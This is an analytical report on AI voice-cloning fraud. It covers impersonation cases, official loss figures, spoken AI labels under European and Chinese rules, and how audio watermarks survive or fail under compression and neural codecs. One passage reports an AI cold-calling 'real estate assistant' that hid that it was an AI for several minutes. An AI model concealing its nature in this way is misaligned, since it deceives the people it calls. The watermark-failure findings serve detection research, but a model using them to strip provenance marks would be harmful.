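Recognition mattered much more in Italy in early 2025. Callers posing as staff of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and sometimes as Crosetto himself, told rich businesspeople that the state needed money to free kidnapped Italian journalists. VnExpress' *Italian billionaires fall victim to AI-driven scam mimicking defense minister's voice* lists Prada's chairman, Patrizio Bertelli, and Tod's owner, Diego Della Valle, among the people they contacted.

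Massimo Moratti, an oilman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. The callers asked him for a second million (ANSA, *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history*, 2025). Police found the money he had sent in a foreign account and froze it (Reuters, *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice*, 2025), and prosecutors put two people under investigation (ANSA, *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case*, 2025). The story of a secret ransom explained both why a minister would phone in person and why the businessman should not discuss it with anyone.

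Several people heard the fake Crosetto, which is stronger evidence of cloning than one person's account, though a single human impressionist could have fooled them all. Prosecutors describe the voice as AI-generated, but there is no confession or laboratory test in these reports.

Lawyers have a similar authority over their clients. In São Paulo, a gang cloned lawyers' voices and took around R$10 million from at least 12 victims in six months, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Lawyer Voice Cloning Used in Major Fraud Scheme in São Paulo* (2026). Police arrested several suspects. Arrests can help with attribution because investigators can search suspects' phones and computers for the cloning software and voice samples.

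### A public figure addressing many people

The robocall in President Biden's voice went out on January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary. It used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey" (NHPR, 2024), and told voters that their vote "makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday", according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. This falsely suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November (WBUR, 2024). A false caller number made the calls appear to come from a former chairwoman of the state's Democratic Party.

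The call cost nobody money, and the number of people it kept from voting can't be determined. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary with write-in votes.

The evidence of cloning is stronger in the Biden robocall case than in any of the fraud cases. Voters had the message on voicemail, and Paul Carpenter, who made the audio, showed NBC News how he had done it with ElevenLabs in about 20 minutes. He produced screenshots of text messages and payments, and Steven Kramer, the consultant who hired him, confirmed his account, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. Kramer said he wanted to prompt stricter rules on deepfakes. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, fined him $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025.

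The case could be proved partly because many people received the same audio and the supposed speaker, the president, could deny it the next day. When a gang calls one mother, there is no public recording and there are few witnesses.

Scammers also use cloned voices of public figures to sell fraudulent investments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Unlike unrecorded calls, advertisements like these leave files that investigators can examine.

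### How much a victim's certainty proves

The table sorts the main cases by the grounds for saying that software made the voice.

| Case | Reported loss | Grounds for believing it was a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | No money | Recordings, plus admissions by the maker and his client |
| São Paulo lawyers, 2026 | About R$10 million | Police investigation and arrests |
| Crosetto calls, 2025 | Nearly €1 million, later frozen | Several targets' accounts and a criminal investigation |
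| Osceola voicemail, 2026 | None reported | A recording and the sheriff's statement |
| British energy company, 2019 | $243,000 | One executive's recognition of his boss |
| Martinez kidnapping call, 2026 | $5,400 | A mother's recognition of her daughter |

Without a recording, even a very confident listener can establish little about who or what was speaking. TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'* (2026) quotes a man who got a call, apparently from his wife, asking for a credit card to pay for gas. She was at home with him, and their car was a Tesla, which doesn't use gas. He was sure the voice sounded like hers, apart from an odd cadence. He knew she had not made the call, which most victims don't know at the time, but he could not tell whether he had heard a clone, a mimic or a stranger with a similar voice, and he wished he had recorded it. He guessed that a person was speaking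 through a voice filter because the replies came too quickly for AI. Quick replies are no longer good evidence of a human speaker, because text-to-speech can now start within a tenth of a second.

Publicity also biases the evidence. Parents who do not recognise the voice hang up, and few of them go to the police or a reporter. Nearly everyone who pays is therefore certain of the voice, whether it came from a clone or an actor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an actor convinces one parent in fifty and a clone convinces one in two. If gangs with actors make 25 times as many calls as gangs with clones, they produce just as many convinced victims, so a victim's certainty does not show which method was used. The effect holds whenever callers can easily try many families.

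Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. This helps explain why cloned voices work, but it applies equally to an actor with a similar voice.

A good reply to this scepticism is that cloning is now so cheap that a gang with a sample of the voice has little reason to hire an actor. Instant cloning costs a few dollars a month, and Arshad reports that Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, easily cloned voices from public audio with four of the six products it assessed. Those four only asked users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. Calls are also rarely recorded, so investigators who accepted only recordings and confessions as proof would find almost no cloned voices even if gangs used them every day.

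Even with cheap software, a gang that wants to clone a daughter's voice has to find a recording of it online and connect it to her mother's phone number, while a caller with a sobbing accomplice can dial at random. Signs of this research are therefore better evidence of cloning than the victim's confidence about the voice. A caller who has the daughter's number, as in Boone County, is more likely to have cloned her voice than one who opens with "I have your daughter" and waits for the mother to supply the name. By this standard, many reported cases probably did involve clones, but few are strong evidence on their own.

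### What the official figures count

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. A complaint is marked this way if it refers to artificial intelligence, so the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The count also covers every use of AI, including fake social media profiles and chatbots that write romantic messages.

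Four of the FBI's crime types roughly match the four kinds of impersonation. Confidence and romance fraud includes scams in which the fraudster poses as a relative. Business email compromise, despite its name, includes payment fraud by phone and in virtual meetings.

| FBI crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
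| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some of that money went to people who used cloned celebrity voices, but the FBI does not separate it from money lost to chatbots and fake videos. The only figure close to a total for cloned voices covers "distress" scams, in which the caller mimics a loved one. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, about half of one percent of the AI total. Headlines that put $893 million beside a story about a daughter's cloned voice therefore suggest a loss more than a hundred times larger than the FBI's figure for such calls.

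The figures cannot show a trend either, because the FBI did not record the AI mark in 2023 or 2024, according to a note in the report's tables for victims aged 60 and over. A single case can also dominate the annual figures. The $108 million that Cole mentions is more than three times all AI-related business email losses in 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports about impostors in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). Government impostors took about $920 million of this, and reported losses to all kinds of fraud were about $16 billion, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC reports $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025* (2026).

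These totals cover impersonation by any means and do not separate out cloned voices. Reports of government impostors rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. The FTC and FBI figures cannot be added together, because one victim may complain to both.

### Surveys and the size of the undercount

Victims often don't report scams, so surveys should catch more cases than complaints do. Arshad reports that Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total. Survey respondents judged that about 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2% of the FBI's complaints. The comparison is rough, since the FBI also counts businesses and crimes other than scams. Gallup's 12% includes fake pictures and video as well as voices, and Arshad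 notes that it may be too low because victims do not always realise that AI was involved.

Figures from security companies deserve less trust. In 2023 McAfee, which sells protection against online threats, published a survey in which one adult in four said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Including "someone they knew" greatly raises the number. If each respondent would hear about a scam against any of 50 friends and relatives, a quarter of respondents would answer yes even if only one person in 180 had been a victim. One in ten said it had happened to them, but they were identifying clones by ear, which the listening experiments show people do badly.

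McAfee's widely quoted finding that three seconds of audio produce an "85% match" refers to the similarity between two voices. It does not mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners. Companies that estimate total losses to voice cloning have to start from reports or surveys like these and add assumptions about unreported cases, and these companies usually sell products to counter the fraud.

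Scams that use relatives' cloned voices would account for a small share of fraud losses even if they were greatly undercounted. If actual losses to distress calls were a hundred times what victims reported to the FBI, they would be about $500 million a year, compared with $7.2 billion in reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which victims also underreport. The harm to one household is easier to establish than the national total. Del Mastro lost $5,400 and believed for five hours that her daughter might die.

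## Labelling a voice in sound alone

Fraudsters will not announce their clones, so spoken labels depend on people who use cloned voices openly, such as broadcasters, advertisers, political campaigns and companies with automated phone lines. Even for them, labelling a voice is harder than labelling a photograph.

### Time instead of space

A spoken label takes up listening time, whereas a viewer can see a label on a photograph together with the picture and look at either for as long as she likes. "This voice was generated by AI" is six words, which take about 2.4 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The label either delays the message by that long or plays over it and makes both harder to follow.

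Once spoken, the label is gone. A driver who switches on the radio a minute into an item never hears it. Anyone who cuts the first three seconds from a file removes it cleanly, whereas cropping the corner of a photograph usually takes some of the picture too. People also listen with half their attention. About a third of Germans listen to podcasts every month, mostly while exercising, commuting or doing housework, according to research that Hebbel-Seeger (2026) cites in *Voices of Authority?!*

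A screen would solve much of this, because a written label can stay visible while the sound plays. But many landline phones have no screen, and people holding a mobile phone to their ear can't see its screen. Blind listeners may get nothing from a written label unless software reads it aloud. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study with sighted and blind people, found that current AI indicators rely heavily on visual display. It proposes pairing on-screen text with a spoken version, in levels: first the words "AI-generated", then the name of the tool, then a full record on request. A phone call has time for the first level and perhaps the second.

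### The European code

The European Commission published the final version of its code of practice on 10 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*. Its audio rules cover deep fakes, which in speech are mostly voice clones. Companies that sign the code agree to begin the audio with a short, plain-language disclaimer in English or the language of the content. Listeners must hear it no later than their first exposure to the clone and be able to recognise it without sustained attention.

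The English option is weak because an English sentence before a Portuguese message meets the wording but will not help a grandmother who speaks only Portuguese. Bontcheva and colleagues do tell companies to consider the audience's age and language skills, which should rule this out if companies follow it.

For long or live audio, companies add reminders at regular intervals "where appropriate", and at minimum after interruptions such as advertisements. One stated purpose is to label clips that people cut from a longer recording. Reminders can be spoken sentences, tones or earcons, which are short identifying sounds like the chime before an airport announcement. If there is a screen, as on a smartphone or in a car, the company also shows a written label. For people with hearing difficulties, the code mentions a vibration before the audio starts. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical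 get lighter treatment, so the label for a radio play can go in the programme description.

An earcon can replace the spoken disclaimer only if the company also teaches the public what it means, for example through information campaigns or repeated explanations. There is no common European sound yet, but a task force is to develop one. In tests of visual icons for the code, those that included a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than those without one, which gives some reason to doubt that a sound without words will work.

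The first draft, from December 2025, required a disclaimer only at the beginning of audio shorter than 30 seconds and repeated disclaimers in longer formats, according to *The AI Office has published its first code of practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The final text has no threshold. If the draft had applied to the 40-second Biden robocall, the caller would have had to announce the clone at least twice. Under the final text, he would have had to announce it once and could then have decided whether a reminder was appropriate. The change means that a 40-second birthday greeting doesn't need a repeated disclaimer, but it also removes the only part of the rule that an outsider could check by timing the recording.

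### China's four tones

China's rules are more detailed and have applied since 1 September 2025. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard, an audio label is either spoken or rhythmic. A spoken label must say that artificial intelligence generated or synthesised the content. The speaker must use a normal pace, roughly 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that pace, the six characters for "generated by artificial intelligence" take between 2.25 and 3 seconds.

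The rhythmic label is four sounds, short-long and then short-short, which is Morse code for the letters A and I. The standard sets no pitch or duration and requires only that the rhythm be clear and distinguishable. In Morse code, a long tone and the gap between letters each last as long as three short tones, and the gap between tones within a letter lasts as long as one. The whole label therefore lasts as long as eleven short tones. With short tones of a tenth of a second, that is 1.1 seconds, less than half the length of the spoken label.

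Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a newsletter report on the views of an official at the internet regulator, describes rhythm cues as a lighter-touch method. They are lighter for the producer and for listeners who know them, but other listeners could easily mistake four beeps on a phone line for a network signal. The Chinese standard has no equivalent of the European condition that companies explain the sound.

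The Chinese rules on placement are also looser for audio than for video. A video label must appear in the opening frame, for at least two seconds, in letters no smaller than 5% of the frame's shortest side. An audio label has to appear only once, at the beginning, middle or end. A listener can therefore hear an entire message in a cloned voice before learning that it was synthetic, which the European code does not allow. For voice assistants and automated customer service, "beginning" and "end" refer to one round of interaction, so a company may have to repeat the label throughout a conversation. A one-second cue makes more sense there than a spoken sentence. The companion regulation, *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), also allows a prominent sign in the app's interface instead of an audible label.

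### A message, a podcast and a clip

Suppose a company sends its customers a 20-second voice message in a clone of its founder's voice, with her consent. Under the final European code, the message opens with "This voice was generated by AI", which takes up 12% of its length. If customers play it in a messaging app, the company also shows a written label. The company does not need to repeat the disclosure later in the message.

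Customers cannot tell from those six words whether the founder approved the message. "The founder approved these words, and an AI system generated her voice" makes that clear, but its twelve words take 4.8 seconds to say, almost a quarter of the message. A caption under a photograph could include the longer version without adding any listening time.

If the company makes a 40-minute podcast with the same clone, the opening disclaimer takes up only a tenth of one percent of the running time. The difficulty is the reminders, because the code sets no interval for them. If someone posts a ten-second clip from the podcast, the clip has an audible label only when a reminder falls inside it. The table gives the chance that a ten-second clip from a random point contains a complete 2.4-second announcement.

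| Announcements in the podcast | Share of running time | Chance that the clip contains one |
|---|---|---|
| At the start and after two advertising breaks | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Every five minutes | 0.8% | 2% |
| Every minute | 4% | 12% |
| Every 7.6 seconds | 32% | 100% |

The last row follows from the lengths. For every ten-second stretch to contain a whole 2.4-second spoken label, a new label must begin at least every 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 seconds, which is too often for a podcast to keep its listeners. With the 1.1-second Morse cue, the labels would still take up 12% of the running time. Reminders spaced widely enough for listeners to tolerate will almost never appear in a short clip.

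People clip the most striking sentence rather than a random one, and someone who wants to deceive will avoid the reminder or cut it out. The written label in the podcast app is not included in the clip. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to work with platforms to preserve labels, and a watermark that ran through the whole recording would be present in any part of it, if it survived. Otherwise, whether the clip is labelled depends on the person who posted it.

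### What people do once they know

The most direct evidence on spoken labels comes from chatbots that did not imitate a particular person. In *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or humans. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7% and calls became much shorter.

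Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. They randomly assigned 11,000 Chinese truck drivers to versions of a dispatcher's call from a freight platform. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The purpose of the call probably explains much of the difference, since a driver looking for loads has a reason to stay on the line that the target of a sales call lacks.

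The freight experiment also tested interjections and filler words, which raised the response rate by over 5.6% and the length of conversations by 24.9%. They improved results even when the chatbot had identified itself, and drivers were more willing to share information with the humanised version. A chatbot can therefore label itself honestly at the start and still regain the trust it loses by doing so if it sounds more human.

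Both experiments show that people act on a spoken label, and why a company might leave it out. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a sales call that a radio host in Brisbane got in May 2026. The caller, a "real estate assistant" named "Daniel", did not at first disclose that it was an AI system, and she took several minutes to realise.

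On the radio, knowing that a voice is synthetic mostly affects how people feel. The research firm Crowd React Media tested a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder on 1,326 weekly listeners, according to *Study*, a July 2026 article in the trade publication Radio Ink. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard AI versions. The first group called its clips human 59% of the time and the second 55%, which gives a d′ of 0.10, the same as for Lavan's listeners with clones. The overall appeal of the first clip was 60% with the human voice and 61% with the synthetic one.

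After the researchers revealed the source, 48% of those who had heard the actor had a higher opinion of the clip and 4% had a lower one. Among those who had heard AI, 25% had a higher opinion and 20% a lower one. Learning that a voice was human improved opinions more often than learning that it was synthetic worsened them, so a station gains more by advertising real presenters than it loses by disclosing AI. iHeartMedia, a large American broadcaster, already runs a "Guaranteed Human" campaign.

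Listeners found out only afterwards, though, and some of the anger was about concealment. One listener wrote that it felt "like the station is lying to listeners". Participants in a small Australian survey similarly described feeling "disappointed and cheated" when they discovered that a voice was synthetic, according to the ADM+S Centre's *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026). A label at the start might provoke less resentment, but the radio survey did not test one.

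### Knowing and still believing

A label can convince people that content is synthetic without undoing its influence. In the three experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a fake video of someone appearing to admit guilt. Some first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake. The warning weakened the video's effect, but the video still made warned participants think the person guiltier, including those who said they believed the warning. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not help people recognise the fake, but it lowered their belief in the person's guilt, so it would presumably weaken a genuine confession too. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a later study with a fake witness, found no benefit from adding attacks on the witness's credibility.

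Results for other media are similar. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A drop of 0.25 moves an average person to about the 40th percentile of those who saw no label. The labels reduced willingness to share about half as much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans found policy messages equally persuasive whether the label named an AI model, the label named a human expert, or there was no label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), readers found labelled text less accurate and less interesting, but their support for the policy did not change significantly.

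Evidence for sound alone is very thin. Hebbel-Seeger played the same five-and-a-half-minute AI-generated podcast to 60 people and told only half of them that AI had made it. He reports that those who knew felt less need to check the facts, the opposite of what a label is meant to achieve. I would not rely on this result, because it was the only significant one of four comparisons, and four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time even if there were no real effects. The direction is also unclear, because the paper's note on the scale gives 1 as "fully agree", which would mean that the informed group, with the lower average, felt *more* need to check.

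None of these experiments involved a frightened person on the phone, but they suggest that a label heard at the start of a distress call would help mainly by making the victim hang up, as the sales customers did. If she stayed on the line, the voice might still affect her even though she knew it was synthetic.

### Voices without a label

If some synthetic voices carry labels, people may assume that the others are real. Psychologists who study fact-checking call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this research and reports that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. AI labels on images can have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated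 with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

The best evidence against the worry that a missing AI label reassures listeners comes from the "verified source" label in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment. That label is a much stronger reassurance than a missing AI label, so if it had little effect, a missing label should have less. Participants spent about 32 seconds less on clips with the label, which may mean it put them at ease. But they marked only three percentage points less of the synthetic speech, a difference that chance could explain. The listeners were few and all on the lookout for fakes, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about seven points.

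When honest users label their cloned voices, listeners have reason to be more confident that an unlabelled voice is human, but not that it is honest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 voice messages, 900 come from real speakers, 80 are clones from honest users and 20 are clones from fraudsters. Without labels, a message has a 10% chance of being a clone and a 2% chance of being a fraud. If every honest user labels their clones and no fraudster does, 920 messages remain unlabelled. The chance that one of these is a clone falls to 2.2%, but the chance that it is a fraud rises slightly, also to 2.2%, because only honest messages have been labelled.

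On the phone, few people can yet draw either conclusion, because synthetic callers do not reliably say that they are synthetic. If companies begin to disclose this routinely, people may come to expect the disclosure and take its absence as a sign that the caller is human, which would help a fraudster using a cloned voice.

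## How cloned speech is marked, and whether the marks survive

Cloning software can mark its output without the user's cooperation, so a mark is the only kind of disclosure that could accompany a fraudulent call. This works only if the software adds the mark, the mark survives transmission over the phone network, and a device at the other end checks for it.

### Signed metadata

The main technical standard for signed metadata is C2PA, which an industry coalition maintains. The software that creates an audio file computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the file. It writes the hash into a record with a statement such as "an AI system generated this audio", and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then use the signature to check which company made the statement, and the hash to check whether the file has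 changed since.

A signed record almost never gives a false positive, because nobody signs one by accident. It can also hold details that wouldn't fit in a three-second spoken label. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to include the name of the AI system, the provider and the time of creation.

The hash is also the weak point. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, point out that it links the record to the file only while the file's bytes stay unchanged. When a platform re-encodes an upload, it strips or invalidates the record, and the clip then circulates without its history.

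A phone call cannot carry signed metadata because it has no file to attach the metadata to. The caller's phone cuts speech into pieces, usually a fiftieth of a second long, compresses each one and sends it, and the receiving phone builds new sound from what arrives. If a fraudster plays a signed clip into a call, the metadata stays on his computer. Even if someone forwarded it separately, the hash would not match the sound at the other end. A calling app could in principle send signed information alongside the sound, but both phones would need the same app.

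If content loses its C2PA record, a watermark in it can carry a key that leads to a stored copy. In September 2026, the coalition's list of methods for recovering records had 53 entries across all media, 44 of them watermarks. A watermark is also the only kind of mark that can survive a phone call.

### Two networks trained together

Most researchers now compare their watermarks with AudioSeal, published in 2024. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes in speech *x* and produces a very faint sound *w*. The marked speech is *x* + α*w*, where α sets the strength of the mark. A larger α makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to hear. The detector takes in any audio and estimates, moment by moment, whether the mark is present.

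The developers train the generator and detector together with two penalties. The first grows with the audible difference between marked and unmarked speech, allowing for the way loud sounds hide quiet ones. The second grows when the detector misses a mark or reports one that isn't there. Using both pushes the generator towards a mark that the detector can find but people can't hear, since the first penalty alone would teach it to add nothing and the second alone would allow a loud whistle. The developers also filter, compress and otherwise alter the marked speech before it reaches the detector, so the generator learns to put the signal where it survives those changes.

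Because AudioSeal's detector judges each moment separately, it can find one marked sentence inside a genuine recording. Its score for a whole clip is the share of short frames it classes as marked. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 in their main test, and none of their unmarked clips scored above 0.24. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which could identify the company that made the clip.

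*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on AudioSeal, describes a test on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. After edits such as filtering, echo, noise and MP3 compression, the detector scored a marked clip higher than an unmarked one about 97% of the time on average. However, the researchers chose the accuracy threshold separately for each kind of edit, while a detector in everyday use has to work with one threshold, without knowing what has happened to the audio.

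In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), storing speech with fewer bits per sample caused AudioSeal's detector to flag between 6.8% and 99.3% of unmarked clips as marked, depending on the speech generator and the number of bits. A threshold that works on clean audio may therefore produce false positives on audio that has been processed.

### Marks made during generation

AudioSeal marks cloned speech after a model has generated it, so a provider can use AudioSeal with any cloning model and replace it without changing the model. But marking is a separate step, so people who download the cloning software can skip it.

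Juvela and Wang (2024), in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis*, built the mark into the speech generator itself, so there is no separate marking step to skip. They trained a vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, together with a detector of synthetic speech. In this kind of training, the generator is usually trained to fool the detector or to ignore it, but this one was trained to make its speech slightly easier to recognise as synthetic.

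Juvela and Wang measured detection with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses synthetic speech as often as it flags real speech. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The rate was 0.3% on uncompressed audio and 42% after compression at 16 kilobits a second with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. They then trained the system on speech compressed at several bitrates. This lowered the rate after the same compression to 10.5%, but raised it from 0.3% to 4.4% on uncompressed audio. Training only on the lowest bitrate halved the 10.5% rate, but 20 listeners rated that version's speech the least natural.

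Other systems add the mark earlier, while a model is choosing the codes that will become speech. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* describes one such mark. In its tests, one set of signal changes removed every mark added after generation, but the researchers could still detect the built-in mark in 67 to 100% of cases. Detection was less reliable when processing altered the timing of the speech.

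According to *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026), *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) tested only marks added after the speech was generated, but predicted that built-in marks would probably fail in the same way because they are just as faint. The newer result suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for this design. But built-in marks require developers to retrain or adapt the speech generator, and they can't be added to audio that already exists.

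Where the mark is added matters most for models like Qwen's, which anyone can download and run. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers of such models to put the mark in the model itself, so that companies building products on it get the mark without extra work.

### How many wrong bits to forgive

Processing the audio can flip some of the bits in a watermark's message, so whoever runs the detector must decide how many errors to accept. Accepting more errors catches more damaged marks but also leads to more false detections in unmarked audio.

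A detector that looks for a 16-bit message reads 16 bits even from unmarked audio. If each bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of matching a particular message exactly is 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536. If the rule allows one wrong bit, 17 results count as a match (the message itself and the 16 that differ from it by one bit), so the chance rises to 17 in 65,536.

If processing flips each bit of a real mark 10% of the time, all 16 bits survive with probability 0.9^16, or about 18.5%. Exactly one bit is wrong with probability 16 × 0.1 × 0.9^15, or about 32.9%. The looser rule, which accepts both cases, therefore reads the mark about 51% of the time. The table continues the calculation.

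| Wrong bits allowed | Chance that unmarked audio matches | Chance of reading the damaged mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 65,536 | 19% |
| 1 | 17 in 65,536 (1 in 3,855) | 51% |
| 2 | 137 in 65,536 (1 in 478) | 79% |
| 3 | 697 in 65,536 (1 in 94) | 93% |

The best rule depends on how rare marked clones are. If a phone company checked 10,000 calls, one of which contained a marked clone, the strict rule would produce on average 0.19 correct alerts and 0.15 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts would be right. Allowing one error would produce 0.51 correct alerts and 2.6 false ones, so only about one alert in six would be right. The looser rule catches far more clones, but customers would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

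Kazempourradi and colleagues wanted the probability of a chance match to be at most one in a million, which no matching rule for a 16-bit message can achieve. A detector such as AudioSeal's can compensate by also requiring a high score for the presence of the mark, but it is hard to prove that this score rarely produces false positives. AudioSeal gave none on the 46 unmarked recordings in their benchmark, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%. They calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 independent recordings with no false positives.

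Lengthening the message to 32 bits and allowing up to four errors makes a false match less likely than under the strict 16-bit rule, at about 1 in 104,000. At the same 10% flip rate, the detector would also read the mark 79% of the time instead of 19%. But the 32 bits have to share the same faint signal, so each is weaker and flips more easily.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, put a 32-bit message into speech and passed it through EnCodec, a neural codec. The first version of their watermark got 78.8% of the bits right. After they trained it on speech that had gone through EnCodec, it got 95.6%. Under the rule that forgives four errors, this lower flip rate would raise the share of messages read from about 16% to about 99%. However, a predicted score for sound quality fell from 3.73 to 3.51.

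### What ordinary processing does to a mark

Developers usually test their watermarks against distortions they choose themselves. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared four methods under the same conditions, using a benchmark called RAW-Bench. They marked uncompressed speech, music and everyday sounds with AudioSeal, SilentCipher, Timbre and WavMark, then applied 20 kinds of processing, each at a mild and a harsh setting. Five expert listeners helped distinguish changes that people would not hear from changes that they would hear but accept.

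On untouched audio, all four detectors recovered the complete message at least 96% of the time. After MP3 compression at the harsh setting, AudioSeal and Timbre recovered 92%, but WavMark fell to 29% and SilentCipher to 14%. Neural codecs were the hardest test. After EnCodec, AudioSeal recovered 65% of messages and the other three recovered none. After the Descript Audio Codec, another neural codec, none of the four recovered any.

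The researchers then retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher on all the distortions, including the neural codecs. AudioSeal improved to 79% on EnCodec but stayed at zero on the Descript codec. The researchers suspect it did better on EnCodec because its design borrows from EnCodec's.

Özer and colleagues think compression may be a fundamental problem for watermarks. A watermark hides information in the parts of a sound that people can't hear, while a codec saves space by discarding those parts. If both improve, the researchers expect the codec to remove the watermark, particularly since the codec is usually applied last.

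The argument is strong against marks that rely only on parts of the audio that listeners can't hear. It is weaker against marks that change something the codec has to keep, but too slightly for listeners to notice. Several teams tried marks of this second kind in 2026.

*LATENT-MARK* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) marks a recording by shifting the numbers that a neural codec computes from the sound before compressing it. The method picks a secret direction in the space of those numbers and adjusts the sound wave in 150 small steps until their average shifts that way. The detector feeds a clip into the codec and checks for the shift. After one pass through SNAC, the codec the mark was tuned for, the detector still found the mark in 81% of audiobook clips and 93% of studio speech clips, compared with 0 to 8% for older methods.

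Latent-Mark carries no message and shows only that a mark is present. It works best on codecs related to those it was tuned on, and its success rate on unrelated codecs was roughly 50 to 70%. A version tuned to several codecs at once also falsely detected marks in 10% of unmarked audiobook clips and 20% of unmarked studio speech, which would make it useless for screening calls.

Chernin and Fetaya's method, CRAW, keeps a message but shortens it to ten bits. They trained the mark to survive a neural codec called FACodec and several kinds of ordinary processing. Training made the mark robust but made the audio sound worse, so they removed the mark from the tenth of the signal where it hurt quality most. They also included three copies of each bit and took a majority vote. If each bit flips independently 10% of the time, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In their tests, repetition beat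 two more sophisticated error-correcting codes.

The comparison of CRAW with rival methods used 2,620 speech clips. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses marks or reports false ones. Each threshold was set so that 1% of clean, unmarked clips would be wrongly flagged as marked, which limits F1 to about 0.995 in practice.

| Processing | WavMark | AudioSeal | Timbre | AWARE | CRAW |
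|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Removing everything above 2 kHz | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.995 |
| MP3 at 8 kilobits a second | 0.000 | 0.858 | 0.885 | 0.458 | 0.994 |
| EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.987 |
| TiCodec, another neural codec | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.826 |
| Heavy noise, then noise removal | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.629 | 0.944 |

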